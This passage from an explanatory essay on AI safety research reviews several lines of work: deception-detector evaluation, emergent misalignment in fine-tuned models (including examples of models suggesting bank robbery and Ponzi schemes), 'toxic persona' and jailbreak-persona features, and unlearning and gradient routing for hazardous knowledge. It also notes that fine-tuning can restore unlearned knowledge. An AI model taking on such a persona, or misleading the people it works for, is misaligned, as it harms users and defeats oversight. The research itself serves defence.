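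This is evidence against a common trace that fine-tuning can easily find, but only weak evidence that no common trace exists. Hopkins and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal mechanisms, and the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when they simply asked it. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter of them changed when another model checked them with more information. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need, because they can't confidently label enough cases as deceptive or honest. Even a perfect lie detector would miss the plan in Soares's story, because sending instructions on a convenient weekday doesn't involve saying anything false.

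### Emergent misalignment

A trait is easier to study when researchers can produce it on demand. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Their fine-tuning data contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw.

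Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They also fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and others on good advice for comparison. They asked each model 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, whereas training on good advice had no such effect.

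In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in four open models. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers in a single area and sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

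| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

After fine-tuning on good answers in the same areas, no model gave misaligned answers more than 0.42 per cent of the time, or one answer in 240. The narrow training therefore caused a broad change, though most answers were still not misaligned.

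A dataset can cause misalignment even when only some of its examples are bad. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment in GPT-4o when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up three-quarters of the coding data.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features to see what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 features whose average strength on the test questions had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Many of the other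 nine related to sarcasm or satire.

This suggests how narrow training can have broad effects. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice tends to strengthen a character who gives bad advice, because that makes the answers in the fine-tuning data more likely. The same character also does other bad things, so the model may start doing them too.

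Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. In each model, they chose about 30 candidates whose strength had changed during fine-tuning and whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when turned up individually. The most powerful, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced 62 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Steering with random features that had also changed during fine-tuning almost never caused misalignment. At the best strength for each feature, random features averaged at most 0.2 per cent misaligned answers in the three models tested, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the chosen features. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to a general disturbance from steering.

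The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a related method that doesn't require an SAE. Like the directions that Ong and colleagues used, a persona vector comes from contrasting examples of a trait. An automated process produces these examples from only a written description of the trait. Subtracting the vector while the model runs can suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. Developers can also use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present.

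### One direction, many behaviours

In this case, one direction among millions, the toxic persona feature, can produce or suppress much of the misalignment. These results weaken the claim that a bad trait must be spread too thinly over useful habits for anyone to find it. The feature also perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models across the datasets that Wang and colleagues examined. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

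But a direction that affects so many behaviours is not a module for any one of them, and no single direction accounts for the whole trait. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal actions but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. Steering with a single feature did not reproduce the mixture of misbehaviours in any of the fine-tuned models.

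The features that cause misalignment can also differ from those that reduce it. When Vetter and colleagues turned down one feature in Gemma 2, the misalignment rate fell to nearly 1 per cent in all three areas. But turning down the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably reduce it. One possible reason is that several features can each produce the trait on their own, though a particular model's misalignment may instead come from features other than these. Turning up features that fine-tuning had suppressed, such as those related to refusal and to the model's role as an assistant, also reduced misalignment.

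Both groups turned a feature down by adding a negative multiple of its direction at every token. This differs from deleting the feature because it can push the activation well past the point where the feature is absent. Their check for side effects was also loose, since it allowed up to 10 per cent of answers to become incoherent. Permanently deleting a villain's direction might also make a model worse at writing fiction or recognising attempts to misuse it, since these features respond to such text.

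Further training can remove a broad trait without removing the narrow habit that came with it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four good examples per step. Secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But after longer training, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. This suggests that the broad misalignment and the coding habit are partly separable.

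None of this tests Soares's argument very directly. The misaligned models often behaved like cartoon villains, and the researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for. Soares is concerned with plans that arise from ordinary problem-solving, without any villainous character to detect.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Classifiers offer a simpler test of whether researchers can remove an unwanted concept. In 2024, Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), in which the user finds the SAE features that most affect a classifier's answers, reads their descriptions, and removes those that should be irrelevant to the task.

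Marks and colleagues tested their method on short biographies of nurses and professors. They trained a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M to classify the biographies by profession. In the training data, gender perfectly matched profession, so the probe could learn to recognise gender instead. It was right only 63 per cent of the time on new biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. Removing 55 features related to gender and training the probe a little more raised its accuracy to 93 per cent, the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

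Other researchers objected that the test was too easy, because a few words such as "she" and "Mr" reveal a person's gender. They removed different subsets of the 55 features without further training, and also deleted the gendered words from the training text. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

| Change | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
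|---|---|---|
| All 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 features at the model's input removed | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 removed | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, new probe on an early layer | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Deleting words worked better than removing features, but the probe in that test read a different layer. At the original layer, the probe reached 86.5 per cent. The result is good evidence that SHIFT can remove gender from this classifier, but weak evidence that it could remove a concept that a network must infer from context, such as an intention to mislead.

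The two groups of features also interact. Removing the ten raises accuracy by 22.6 points from the original 63 per cent, and removing the other 45 raises it by 21.0. Removing all 55 raises it by only 25.5 points, less than the 43.6 expected if the two effects added together. The later features may mostly pass on information from the first ten, so that removing either group blocks most of it. Part of the shortfall may also come from a limit on achievable accuracy, because even a classifier trained on balanced data reached only 93 per cent.

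### Why unlearning harms related abilities

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. It is difficult mainly because dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap. Suppose answering a question about making a virus more infectious depends on ten features, seven of which also help with ordinary virology. Removing only the other three may leave the model able to answer, while removing all ten would make it worse at helping a medical student.

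*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, along with an unlearning method called RMU. RMU trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction, so that later layers receive little useful information. It also trains the model to keep its activations on ordinary text as they were. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B, an open model. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

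| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The one-point loss in general knowledge is an average over MMLU's 57 subjects, and the damage was concentrated in those closest to the target. Accuracy fell sharply in virology and computer security but held up much better in college biology and computer science. The small average loss therefore makes the method look more precise than it is.

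Targeting SAE features doesn't solve this problem. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) looked for biology features in small Gemma models. Changing individual features could make a model fail some of the hazardous biology questions with few side effects outside biology. Setting the features to zero was not effective, so the researchers had to push them to negative values. When they changed several features together to remove more topics, the side effects were as large as RMU's or larger.

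Low scores after unlearning also don't prove that the knowledge is gone. Fine-tuning can often restore it quickly, which suggests that many methods block access to it but leave much of it in the weights. As with self-repair after an ablation, testing the altered model may reveal little about what remains inside it.

### Confining knowledge during training

Developers could avoid having to find the knowledge afterwards by deciding in advance where the model will store it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which weights each training example can change. Ordinary training computes a gradient g, which says how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask m that depends on the example:

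new weights = old weights − η(m × g)

Here η is the step size, and the multiplication is entry by entry. If the mask is 1 for a chosen group of weights and 0 for all others, training on the example changes only that group. For instance, a developer can use this mask for every text about viruses and delete the chosen weights after training.

Cloud and colleagues used this method to confine particular topics to one part of a small language model and then remove them. It worked even when they labelled only some of the relevant examples. A likely reason is that once the chosen weights handle a topic, the model also uses them for unlabelled text on that topic, so training stores less of the topic in the other weights.

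Anthropic later developed a variant called selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They tested it by removing one language from a model trained on stories in two languages, and by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The usual alternative is to filter unwanted texts out of the training data, but the model can still learn the topic from any text the filter misses. When some labels were wrong, selective masking removed the target knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than filtering or the earlier form of gradient routing. The removal was also harder to undo than with RMU, as fine-tuning took seven times as many steps to restore the biology knowledge.

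These methods come closer to creating a real module than any method applied to a finished model, but developers have to choose the topic and label the data before training, and reserve part of the network for something they may delete. The tests used models far smaller than commercial ones. Removing knowledge from the weights also doesn't stop someone from supplying it in the prompt. Where two subjects share ideas, developers have to decide which weights should learn the shared part. If the removable weights learn basic cell biology, deleting them makes the model worse at medicine, but if the other weights learn it, the model keeps some of the knowledge a dangerous task requires.

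This seems harder to do for deception. People can label texts about biology, but in Soares's story, every habit behind the plan comes from honest work that nobody would label as deceptive. If a developer confined what the model learns from texts about deception to removable weights, deleting those weights might leave the model worse at recognising a scam but still able to combine its other habits into a plan that misleads someone.
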